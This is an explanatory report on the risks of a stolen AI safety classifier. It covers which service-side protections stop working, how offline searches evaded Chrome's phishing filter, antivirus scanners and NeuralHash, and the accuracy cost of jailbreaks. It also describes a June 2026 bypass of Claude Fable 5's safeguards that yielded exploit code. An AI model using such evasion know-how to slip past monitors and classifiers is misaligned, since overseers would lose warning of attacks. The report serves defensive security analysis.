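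A ban at one company also does not stop an attacker from trying another. Someone banned by Anthropic or OpenAI could switch to a model that FAR.AI found much easier to break. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic began sharing technical clues about the accounts involved with other AI developers and cloud companies, so they could look for the same customers on their own services.

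## Which protections stop working when the classifier is copied?

Rate limits, bans and batch-level monitoring apply only to attempts that reach the company's service, so they don't affect attempts on a private copy. The table shows what happens to each protection while a thief is using a copied classifier that can run by itself.

| Protection | Where it belongs | What happens with a private copy |
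|---|---|---|
| Attempt limit | Service | Nobody counts or caps the attempts |
| Ban | Service | There is no account to close |
| Flag review | Service | No flags reach the company |
| Identity check | Service | Nobody asks who is running the copy |
| Price per query | Service | The company charges nothing, but the thief pays for hardware |
| Hidden score | Service | The thief can read the score |
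| Learning from observed attacks | Both | Past lessons come with the copy, but the company learns nothing from new attempts |

### What stays with the company

Most of these protections depend on records of who sent a request and what else they have sent, and a classifier's weights don't contain those records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company uses them. An account that reaches a set level of risk may go to a more thorough automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, or ban it. Business customers can label requests with an identifier for each of their own users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off a whole app.

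Identity documents are kept even more separate from the classifier. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds customers' IDs and selfies for Anthropic, which does not store the images on its own systems.

Some safeguards combine a trained ability with an account record. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was trained to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. That ability is in the model's weights, but the service switches it on based on the user's account record. Anyone running a stolen copy of Astra could leave the broader refusals off.

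An attacker with a copy no longer pays the company for each query, but a large search still costs money. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated search for bypasses of Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. That figure covers the model under test but not the programs that wrote the attacks. Running a small classifier alone would take much less computation per attempt.

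Searching for a bypass on a copied classifier still takes hardware and skilled labour, both of which cost money. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calculates that its top reward of $26,000 for a universal bypass would pay $520 an hour to a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find one. An attacker with a copy may need fewer hours.

The thief also gets information that the live service withholds. OpenAI gave some outside testers feedback on which stage of its safeguards had blocked an attempt, and found that this let them look for weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. A copied classifier would give a thief a similar view of that one stage, but not of the others.

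### Learning from attacks

The last protection in the table is partly in the classifier and partly in the service. When a company sees a new kind of attack, it can train the classifier to recognise it. This training changes the weights, so a thief who copies them afterwards gets the updated classifier.

Anthropic tested this kind of training with about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It divided them by date and trained a classifier on variations of the attacks in the earlier half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

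The training made the classifier wrongly block more harmless questions on some advanced science question sets, where the rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology examples to the training data could probably correct this.

A company has to see an attack before it can train a classifier on it. On the live service, an attacker's failed attempts give the company examples to train on, possibly before any attempt succeeds, but it gets none from attempts on a private copy. It can still learn from its own testers and from other attackers, and what it learns may also cover the thief's methods.

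### Why the number of attempts matters

A calculation with invented figures shows what an attempt limit can do. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets past a classifier, and attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds for any other. If each attempt has a chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if 1 in 100,000 passes | Chance of at least one success if 1 in 1,000,000 passes |
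|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

An attacker who gets only 100 attempts will almost certainly fail, but one who gets a million will almost certainly succeed. The last column shows a classifier that is ten times harder to get past. This cuts the chance of success in 100 attempts to a tenth of what it was, but an attacker with no limit can cancel out the improvement by making ten times as many attempts.

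A limit of 100 attempts per account gives less protection if attackers can open more accounts. In the first example, a person with 1,000 accounts would have 100,000 attempts and a 63 percent chance of success without stealing the classifier. How much a copy helps an attacker therefore depends on how well the company was keeping banned users out. If accounts are cheap to replace, the attacker already has many attempts, and the main gains from a copy are secrecy and being able to see the classifier's score.

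### Why real attempts are different

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that gives an input a high score will normally do so again, so repeating that input a million times achieves no more than trying it once. Very similar inputs also tend to fail together. A million real attempts may therefore be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

People also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons and received feedback on how complete each answer was. Those who solved the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Even testers who had already solved seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one.

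The difficulty also varies from question to question. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. An average success rate doesn't show this variation and can be badly misleading when used to predict the result of a much longer search.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a classifier has a weakness on one question in ten. One attempt in 10,000 passes on those questions, and none passes on the rest. The average over all questions is still one in 100,000. An attacker who picks a question at random and makes 100 attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of success, the same as before. But a million attempts now succeed only 10 percent of the time, because nine questions in ten have no weakness. A test with 100 attempts per question would give nearly the same result for this classifier as for the one in the first example, even though the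 two would perform very differently against a million attempts.

Published test results have the same limitation. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried to mislead Astra with instructions hidden in material the model was reading. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 percent chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios tested, compared with 27 percent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 150 attempts would be about 59 percent. If a few scenarios account for most of the successes, the figure could be much lower.

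Anthropic's tests of its classifiers do not support the invented rate. Cunningham and colleagues found one high-risk bypass for about every 53,000 attempts on the rebuilt 2025 design and one for every 114,000 on the two-stage design without a probe. These figures are averages over long efforts in which testers built on their earlier attempts, and each high-risk bypass had to work on more than five questions, so they do not give the chance that any single attempt will pass. The worked example shows why the number of attempts matters, but not how many attempts any actual classifier could withstand.

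### Three things a thief might copy

The stolen classifier discussed so far is standalone, meaning it is a separate model that takes in text and produces a score. An example is the second-stage classifier that Cunningham and colleagues trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A standalone classifier can run on another computer without the guarded model, so it is the closest counterpart to a stolen password file.

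A thief who copies an entire standalone classifier may still have only part of what determines the live system's decision. In the earlier example, the live system combined scores to estimate a 44 percent probability of harm. With only the separate classifier, the thief would see its raw score of −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent.

Unlike a classifier that reads text, a stolen probe is of no use without the guarded model, because it takes that model's activations as input. The probe itself is tiny. If each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, the operation count given earlier for the Gemma 3 27B probe implies about 190,000 weights, which would fit in a file of less than a megabyte.

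A thief who steals an activation classifier without the model it guards cannot easily use it with another model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. To use the classifier as intended, the thief would normally need the guarded model too, and could then run that model without the classifier.

A refusal model contains both the verifier and the ability that the verifier protects. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a model's weights as the learnable parameters that encode its core capabilities. Someone who steals a refusal model therefore already has the protected ability, unlike a thief who copies a bank's password file and still has to get to the money.

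Anthropic treats theft of a model's weights as a separate danger from bypasses. Its 2025 report lists seven ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon from an AI model. Two of them involve stealing the weights, either for the thief's own use or to make a version without safeguards available to others. A thief who has the weights can change how the model behaves, so bypassing its refusals is no longer the main concern. Anthropic thinks its security controls would make such a theft very challenging for the vast majority of attackers.

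The seven do not include the theft of a classifier alone. Stealing only the classifier would cause much less direct harm than stealing the model it guards, because a classifier that only produces scores cannot explain how to make a weapon. The thief would still need the live service, or another capable model, to get that explanation.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that stolen weights can lead to targeted attacks as well as replicas of the model, and recommends encryption and access controls. When the stolen model is a classifier, targeted attacks on the service it protects are a greater worry than replicas.

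### What quiet logs mean

A search on the live service leaves evidence even when it fails. OpenAI uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Anthropic uses slower, more powerful classifiers to review past traffic, partly to find bypasses and measure how often people discover them. A company can use these systems to detect a search before it succeeds.

When an attacker has to search for a bypass through the monitored service, a month without an alarm is evidence that no one was searching. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a search in a given month, and that its monitoring would detect nine out of ten searches. After a month without an alarm, the chance that someone was searching falls to about 1 percent. If the attacker would be using a private copy, the monitoring could not detect the search, so the chance would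 stay at 10 percent.

Harmless users and other attackers would still trigger the live classifier, and the company would still log and review those flags. The company's traffic could look normal during a large offline search, just as LastPass had no record of guesses against its stolen vaults.

A company that doesn't know about the theft could take the lack of attacks as a sign of safety and narrow its classifier's safety margin while someone is looking for a way past the classifier. Anthropic, for example, can adjust the size of its classifiers' safety margin, and says the classifiers may change as it learns how they behave in the real world.

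The loss of warning also weakens an argument that Anthropic made in 2025. Anthropic expected to notice and fix highly effective universal bypasses quickly, so that one would be both publicly known and still working on at most about 10% to 20% of days. It also thought an attacker was unlikely to find one privately long before anyone else, because many other people were looking for bypasses to claim rewards or post online. But an attacker with a copy could make many more attempts than people using the live service, which makes a long head start more plausible.

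Some sources of warning do not depend on the logs. A tester might report the same weakness to claim a reward. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for bypasses, and they might notice if the attacker tried to sell one. An attacker who worked alone and told nobody would avoid this monitoring. Unless someone else found the same weakness first, Anthropic could then notice only the theft itself or the attacker's return to the live service.

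## Have copied filters been searched offline before?

Researchers and criminals have both searched copies of security filters offline. They did not have to steal the copies, because the makers had already installed them on customers' computers.

### Chrome's phishing filter

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or another company to collect its customers' passwords. Google's Chrome browser checks each web address against a blacklist of known phishing pages. Some pages are too new to be on the list, so Google also built a classifier into the browser, a local version of one it runs on its servers. By 2015 Chrome had over a billion users, and any of them could reverse-engineer the classifier.

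Liang, Su and colleagues (2016) searched a copy of a browser's phishing filter offline in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*. They found that the filter scored each page with 2,130 rules. Almost every rule checked for one to four features of the page, such as a phrase in its text, and had a weight that set how much it raised or lowered the score. The browser added up the results and converted the total to a score between 0 and 1, using the same formula as Anthropic's probe. It treated a page as phishing if the score was at least 0.5.

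Google hid the features by storing only a hash of each one in Chrome. The browser hashed the features of every page the user visited and looked for matches. Anyone with Chrome therefore had 1,009 hashes on their own computer. Liang and colleagues attacked them by guessing, as a thief would with a stolen password file.

| What the hash concealed | Number of features | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
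| A fixed name that also appears in the browser's code | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Part of a web address | 563 | 426 | 75.7% |
| A word or phrase | 432 | 375 | 86.8% |
| All features | 1,009 | 815 | 80.8% |

The reported running times add up to about 26 hours. The search was this quick partly because Google used a fast hash function and no salts, so a single guess could be compared with many hashes at once. Salts would have been awkward because, with a different one for each feature, the browser would have had to hash every phrase on a page hundreds of times.

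The bigger weakness was that a phishing filter has to match words and addresses that appear on real pages, so Google had a limited set of terms to hash, whereas a bank customer can choose a random password. Liang and colleagues concluded that longer phrases would not have helped enough, because the number of phrases that appear on real pages is also limited.

The recovered features revealed the full contents of 1,807 rules (84.8 percent), part of another 196, and nothing of the remaining 127. Of the 200 rules with the most influence on the score, they revealed 143 fully and 41 partly.

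They then took 100 recent phishing pages and altered them using what they had learned. All 100 opened in the latest version of Chrome without a warning. One page, an imitation of a bank's login page, scored 0.9986 before the changes and 0.2784 afterwards.

A thief who recovers 80 percent of the passwords in a file cannot open the other 20 percent of the accounts. But Liang and colleagues got all of their test pages past Chrome's filter even though they had not recovered all of its features. To get a page past a classifier, an attacker needs to know only enough about it to bring that page's score below the threshold.

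Liang and colleagues could see which changes to a phishing page mattered to Google's filter, and they found ones that took little effort and were easy to hide. Google's developers had expected such attacks to be limited or laborious, because a phisher who changed a page enough to fool the filter would also spoil it as an imitation. That may be true for a phisher who can't see which changes matter.

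### The classifier Google added later

Liang and colleagues also proposed, as a defence, replacing the readable rules with a deep neural network, which builds its own internal features in many layers. They argued that even someone with a complete copy could not work out how to change a page to get the result they wanted.

Google later added a neural network to Chrome's phishing protection, alongside the older filter. The network classifies a page from a screenshot, has 55 hidden layers and takes up about three megabytes. Miao, Feng and colleagues tested it in 2023 in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. They altered 135 real phishing pages that the network could recognise. All 135 then got past it and still looked convincing to a human visitor.

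The network gives each page 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing. Google had hashed the names of these types. Miao and colleagues suspected that each type stood for a company that phishers often imitate, but they could not be sure and did not need to know. The defence proposed in 2016 relied on a copy being of little use to someone who cannot understand its parts. The result from Miao and colleagues shows that an attacker can get past a neural network without that understanding.

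The older filter was still in use, and the 2016 method still worked on it.

According to Miao and colleagues, Chrome also reports a page to Google when the page scores too high on the older local filter. Google then inspects the page and blocks it if it proves to be phishing. A page that passes the local filter does not trigger this report, so it has a better chance of staying off Google's blacklist. Testing unfinished pages on an extracted copy of the filter would let a phisher avoid the reports that testing in Chrome could trigger.

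Miao and colleagues also tried two simple ways of strengthening the network, after which it caught most of the altered pages. This is encouraging, but those pages were made to fool the original network. An attacker with a copy of the improved one would be harder to stop.

Three researchers worked on both studies, so the two teams were not independent. The studies also measure what skilled people can do with a copy, not how often real phishers have done it. Antivirus software is a better place to look for evidence that criminals search this way.

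### Testing malware in private

An antivirus program is a verifier that runs on the customer's computer and decides whether a file is malware, meaning software written to do harm. A malware writer can install the same program and check whether it detects new malware. But many antivirus programs send their makers reports about the files they scan, and these reports may reveal the malware before its writer has used it.

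Legitimate scanning websites run an uploaded file through many antivirus products, but their drawback for criminals is that they share their findings with the products' makers. VirusTotal, one of these sites, stores every file it receives, as the German technology site heise noted in *Operation Endgame*.

Scan4You sold the same test but promised not to share any information about the files customers uploaded. Customers paid a fee and learned which products would detect their files. In the appeal ruling in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, Judge Diaz (2020) called anonymity the service's key feature. Customers could have had the same scan elsewhere, so they were paying for secrecy.

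Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Latvia, ran Scan4You with a childhood friend from at least 2009. In 2018, a US jury convicted Bondars of two conspiracy charges and of aiding computer intrusions, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes a service with at least thousands of users. One user tested malware there that was later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States, which cost one retailer about $292 million.

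Another Scan4You customer developed Citadel, a malware kit that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. The developer connected the kit directly to Scan4You, so Citadel's users could test their malware privately and repeatedly as an ordinary step in making it, without visiting the website.

These figures measure the damage done by malware that customers had tested. Some of that malware might have gone undetected without the testing, so the figures do not show how much of the damage the testing caused. The sentencing court's total loss figure of $20.5 billion has the same limitation.

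Scan4You was less private than its customers believed. *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* is an account by Trend Micro, one of the antivirus companies whose products the service used. Scan4You had switched off the reports that Trend Micro would normally receive about scanned files. But it also let customers check whether security companies had marked their web addresses as dangerous, and it had to query Trend Micro's live servers to do this.

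Trend Micro could see those queries for years. Customers tended to check a web address just before they began a new attack, so the company could often block the address before anyone used it. This is Trend Micro's own account, but the trial record partly supports it. An FBI agent conceded that the investigation may have relied on information from the company.

Within a single service, Trend Micro could not see the tests on local copies, but the tests on its live system exposed attackers.

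Scan4You went offline in 2017. Trend Micro expected Scan4You's users to move to the largest remaining rival, but it saw no significant rise in that service's address checks and concluded that most had stopped using public services of this kind. However, Trend Micro could see only address checks, so it would have missed former customers who tested only files or set up their own collection of antivirus products.

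Demand for such services continued. In May 2025 American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the largest in the world. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, says that investigators made undercover purchases and seized four domains and a server. It also reports an allegation, from the court papers behind the seizure, that email addresses and other data linked the services to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment.

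The Dutch police also put up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users, and said the investigation had produced key evidence about them. These customers had wanted to stay out of antivirus makers' records, but using AVCheck left records there instead. Someone who searches a copy on their own computer doesn't leave records with a third party.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos customers upload to iCloud, its online storage service. Part of the work would happen on the customer's phone or computer. An algorithm called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a 96-bit number, and the system would compare that number with a list made from images that child protection organisations had already identified.

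NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which is supposed to stay the same when someone resizes or crops a picture and to differ when the picture shows something else. A password hash, by contrast, changes completely if someone changes one letter of the password. Apple stressed that NeuralHash is not a classifier. It uses a neural network to check whether two images are the same picture, and cannot detect abuse in a previously unknown image.

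The code was already on Apple's devices before the company switched the system on. That same month, a GitHub user published what they said was a working copy. Within hours, someone else claimed to have produced a collision, a pair of clearly different images with the same hash, as Motherboard reported in *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then tested NeuralHash systematically with a copy extracted from a Mac. They used the hashes of 20,580 pictures of dogs in place of the real list. They tried to alter each of 10,000 unrelated photos so that its hash would match one on the dog list, and succeeded with 90.8 percent. The changes were sometimes conspicuous, but often hard to notice. They also found that slight changes to a picture could stop it from matching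 its original.

A 96-bit number has about 8 × 10^28 possible values. If NeuralHash scrambled its input as thoroughly as a password hash does, matching one particular value by guessing would take about that many attempts. Struppek and colleagues needed about 1,190 steps per photo on average when they succeeded. Having 20,580 hashes to aim at explains only a tiny part of the difference.

#### Apple's reply

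Apple told Motherboard that the published code was a generic version, not the final one. Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, considered the demonstration valid and expected the final version to have collisions too unless Apple changed the function.

Apple also answered that it never meant NeuralHash to be secret. Apple (2021), its published security review, invited researchers to inspect the algorithm on their devices and check that it did what the company said. Apple assumed that some harmless photos would match, and put several further checks on its own side.

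The list of known images was on the device only in encrypted form, and the device could not determine whether a photo had matched. Someone with a copy of NeuralHash could therefore compute hashes but could not learn whether they matched the list, like a person who knows which hash function a bank uses but does not have its password file. This is why Struppek and colleagues used dog images in place of the real list.

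Apple's servers could read the results only after an account had passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. Apple would then check the matching photos with a second perceptual hash, which it ran on its servers and kept private. Apple's staff would look at any that still matched before closing an account or reporting anyone.

Apple had tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and set the threshold so that fewer than one account in a trillion would be flagged by mistake. But those rates measure accidental matches, so they are a poor guide to what happens when someone alters photos on purpose, as the 90.8 percent success rate shows. Against a deliberate attack, Apple was relying on the second hash and the human reviewers.

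Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher in Berkeley, thought this was enough. He believed an attacker with false matches could only annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images until the company found a way to filter them out.

That addresses the worry about framing innocent people, but not the other half of what Struppek and colleagues found, which is that someone could alter a photo so that NeuralHash failed to match it. The second hash and the reviewers would have received only photos that NeuralHash had matched, so they could not have caught the altered one. Bypassing a safety classifier means causing this second kind of failure.

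#### What became of the plan

Apple never put the system into use, and the digital rights group EFF noted in December 2022 that the company had officially dropped the plan. In a letter to a child safety campaign, Apple (2023) said that scanning customers' photos would endanger their security and privacy, and that a tool built to look for one kind of content could be used to look for others, such as political activity. The letter does not mention the extracted code or the collisions, so it is not evidence that they ended the project.

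The West Virginia Attorney General sued Apple over the decision in February 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly let people use iCloud to store and share abuse images. According to ABC7 News' *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years*, the complaint also calls NeuralHash far inferior to PhotoDNA, which Microsoft offers other companies for the same purpose.

### Classifiers that anyone can download

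Some AI companies publish the weights of safety classifiers so that other developers can use them. Meta released the first version of Llama Guard, which judges both the requests sent to a chatbot and its answers, in 2023. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. Developers normally run these classifiers as private copies, and the company that made the classifier cannot see what people try on a private copy.

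A small company that protects its chatbot with an unmodified copy of Llama Guard can still limit requests and ban accounts, but an attacker can download the same classifier and do most of the searching before opening an account.

The downloaded file may not contain everything that determines a verdict. gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content using a written policy that the developer supplies, so two websites can run identical weights and block different things. An attacker with the weights but not a site's policy would have to guess its wording, although many sites publish rules that would give a good idea of it. Developers can also train a published classifier further on their own examples, in which case the version they use differs from the public one.

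### Theft of a private classifier

None of these cases involved the theft of a private safety classifier from a leading AI company. Chrome's filters, the antivirus products and NeuralHash were all on customers' devices, and Meta and OpenAI gave their classifiers away.

Even a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A company might not notice the theft, as LastPass at first did not, especially since a classifier is a much smaller file than a backup of customers' vaults. A company that did notice might keep quiet. LastPass had to warn its customers because the thieves had taken their data, but a classifier's weights are not customer records, and users could do little to protect themselves if they knew.

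A lack of reports would be stronger evidence that copies are not circulating widely than that nobody has one. If criminals were trading a classifier as openly as they advertised Scan4You, the firms that Anthropic pays to watch black markets would have a fair chance of noticing. They would be far less likely to find one careful thief with a single copy.

A lack of known cases would not show that classifiers are hard to steal, because many attackers have little reason to try. FAR.AI's tests showed that some live models can be broken with little effort and without a copy of the classifier, so a stolen classifier would be most useful to someone attacking the best-defended models.

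## Where does the comparison with passwords fail?

Suppose the thief who copied the online shop's password file finds a word whose hash matches Dana's. Many modern hashes are 256 bits long, so a wrong guess has about one chance in 10^77 of matching by accident. Even after a hundred trillion guesses, the thief can safely assume that the matching word is Dana's password. The shop's login page would accept even an accidental match, because it also compares hashes.

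When a request passes a copied safety classifier, that shows this classifier wouldn't block it, but not that it would get anything dangerous out of the guarded model. Almost every request passes, including one for a bread recipe. The system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic flagged 0.05 percent of requests, or 1 in 2,000.

### What a copy cannot test

To get dangerous help from a guarded model, an attacker needs the classifier to pass the exchange, the model to answer instead of declining, and the answer to be correct and useful. A thief who copied only the classifier can test only the first of these. Even that test is incomplete if the system scores each answer together with the request, as Anthropic's newer one does, because the thief has no answers from Claude to score.

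The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(pass) × P(answer, given a pass) × P(useful, given a pass and an answer)

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100 of an attacker's inputs passes the classifier, Claude answers one in ten of those, and one in ten of the answers is useful. One input in 10,000 then succeeds. Without a copy of the classifier, the attacker has to send the live service about 10,000 requests per success, and the classifier blocks 9,900 of them. If the live classifier would give the same verdicts as the copy, an attacker with a copy can discard those 9,900 in private. The attacker still has to send the other 100 to the live service, whereas a thief who has found Dana's password sends only one login.

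In this example, the copy cuts the number of live requests a hundredfold, which is a large gain but much less than a password thief gets. The remaining 100 requests are also harder to notice, because none of them would trigger the classifier. A ban based on blocked requests would therefore never apply, and the company would have to find the 99 failures another way, such as by reviewing stored traffic.

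The attacker also has to recognise a success. Dana's thief knows a password is right because the account opens. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that judging a bomb design takes significant expertise, which makes even human grading of such answers difficult. An attacker without that expertise may not notice that an answer is wrong.

### How much accuracy a bypass costs

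Nikolić and colleagues avoided the grading problem by using questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They set up models to decline these harmless questions, applied eight kinds of bypass, and checked whether the answers that came back were right. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as the share of a model's accuracy that a bypass destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / normal accuracy

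The accuracy after a bypass counts only the questions the model answered. If a model normally gets 90 percent right and gets 60 percent right after a bypass, the tax is one third, the share of its normal accuracy that it lost. All the bypasses got models to answer mathematics questions they had been set up to decline. Some barely reduced accuracy, but the worst removed 92 percent of it, and anyone who counted only refusals would have rated that bypass a success.

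In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported large drops in accuracy in a much stronger model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly, but this fell to 49 percent under one bypass and 32.3 percent under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25 percent right.

This protection has weakened as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7 percent. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, expect future models to lose less. They advise developers not to count on lost accuracy when arguing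 that a model is safe to release.

The 7.7 percent figure may understate how much accuracy an attacker would lose. Zhu and colleagues put the questions to each model in ten different ways and kept the best score for each bypass. They could do this because they had the right answers, which an attacker would not have. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8 percent on the set of questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12 percent on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave a longer task to a version of Opus 4.6 that does not decline requests, and some of the bypasses cut its performance by an average of 40 percent. A weapons project would be more like that longer task than like a multiple-choice test, but one preliminary experiment is weak evidence.

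Attackers' need for a correct answer still helps the defender, but mostly against those who target weaker models or can't check the answers they get.

### Near misses

If a guess is one letter off Dana's password, its hash matches Dana's in about 128 of 256 bits, and so does the hash of a completely wrong guess. Designers of hash functions aim for this so that a thief can't tell how close a wrong guess was.

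NIST lets websites accept passwords with a few kinds of typing mistake, such as a stray space at the end or the wrong case for the first letter. A site that allows this still has to hash each permitted variant and look for an exact match. The thief has a few more acceptable spellings to hit but still can't tell when a guess is close.

A classifier's score does indicate this, and someone with a copy can read it. In a report on attacks against machine learning, NIST (2025) describes attacks where the attacker sees only the final label, not the score, as the "more restrictive setting". A copy removes that restriction, so in this respect losing a classifier is worse than losing a password file.

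A falling score can mislead the attacker, however, because the score is supposed to estimate harm and so also falls when a request stops being harmful. If someone rewords a question about nerve agents until it asks about garden pesticides, the score may drop close to zero, but the answer will be about garden pesticides. The researchers who altered phishing pages for Chrome could see that each page still resembled a bank's website. A person with a copied classifier can reread a reworded request, but can't tell from the copy how the guarded model would understand it or how good the answer would be.

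### One secret or a learned boundary

Dana's password is one secret for one account, and the shop can make Dana replace it after a theft.

A classifier has no secret input that its developer chose and could replace. Training sets the boundary between allowed and blocked requests by adjusting the classifier's weights to fit many examples. To move that boundary for biology questions to Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, Anthropic had to rewrite the classifier's rules, consult experts, produce new training data and retrain the classifier.

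The boundary is also hard to place correctly because useful and dangerous work can look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic parts of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every question about extracting toxins would also block that research.

A thief who wants to get into a particular account has to find that account's password, but someone attacking a classifier can use any bypass that works, and nobody knows how many exist. The attacker can also share a bypass with others, and it can work from any customer's account, whereas sharing a stolen password only gives more people access to the same account. Retraining the classifier to block one bypass may leave others open, so it is not equivalent to resetting a stolen password.

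These differences favour the attacker, but the value of a single bypass depends on how many requests it works on. Cunningham and colleagues call a bypass universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the test requests in one subject area. A narrow bypass may elicit only one specific behaviour.

Universal bypasses have taken longer to find as the classifiers have improved, though there are few cases. Testers found 13 high-risk bypasses in the rebuilt 2025 design. Four of these worked on all eight weapons questions, and the testers estimated that those four took 27 hours each on average. In the design with one classifier for the whole exchange, testers found only one that worked on all eight questions, after 100 hours.

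A thief who has guessed Dana's password can see her order history without guessing again, but a person who has only a narrow bypass may need another for the next stage of a harmful project. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project has ten stages and each needs a separate bypass that takes 15 hours to find. Finding all ten would take 150 hours, longer than the 100 hours one tester spent on a universal bypass.

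### Bypasses that reach only harmless material

Some bypasses give access to nothing dangerous. This is more common with Anthropic's classifiers because they block a safety margin of probably harmless requests as a precaution. In Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity classifiers, requests range from clearly harmless ones, through the margin, to ambiguous ones, such as looking for security flaws in software, and finally to plainly harmful ones. The classifiers block everything from the margin onwards. A bypass that gets only slightly past the boundary therefore reaches only requests that Anthropic would be willing to answer if its classifiers were more precise.

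Anthropic calls this a minor bypass. It expects people to find many of these, and some narrow ones that do reach harmful material.

A case from June 2026 shows how much this distinction can matter. Researchers at Amazon got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

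During the shutdown, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models and reported that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work.

Anthropic was judging its own product at a time when it badly needed the controls lifted, but outsiders can check its claim about other models, since many people have access to those models. The exploit code is harder to dismiss because Anthropic, in a later post, lists developing exploits as a high-risk use that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Judged by the type of task alone, the bypass had got beyond the safety margin. Anthropic could call it minor only because the result gave an attacker nothing new.

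Safety classifiers block some harmless questions as a precaution, and this margin makes it harder for an attacker to search a copy for useful inputs. When the attacker changes a blocked input until it passes, they may have found a way to get dangerous help, or only one of these harmless questions. The copy gives the same result in both cases. A wider margin makes more of the attacker's finds worthless, but it also blocks more questions from honest users.

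A narrower margin has the opposite effects, unless the developer also makes the classifier more accurate. Anthropic says it did both when it updated the biology classifier in August. It checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm.

### How bad is a bypass?

There is no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass. Anthropic has been drafting one for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four criteria to get the level.

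| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works only on one specific flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

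If a bypass scores zero for capability gain, the assessment stops at CJS-0, however broad or easy to use the bypass is. This score drops if a model produces many outputs and only an expert could tell which work, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

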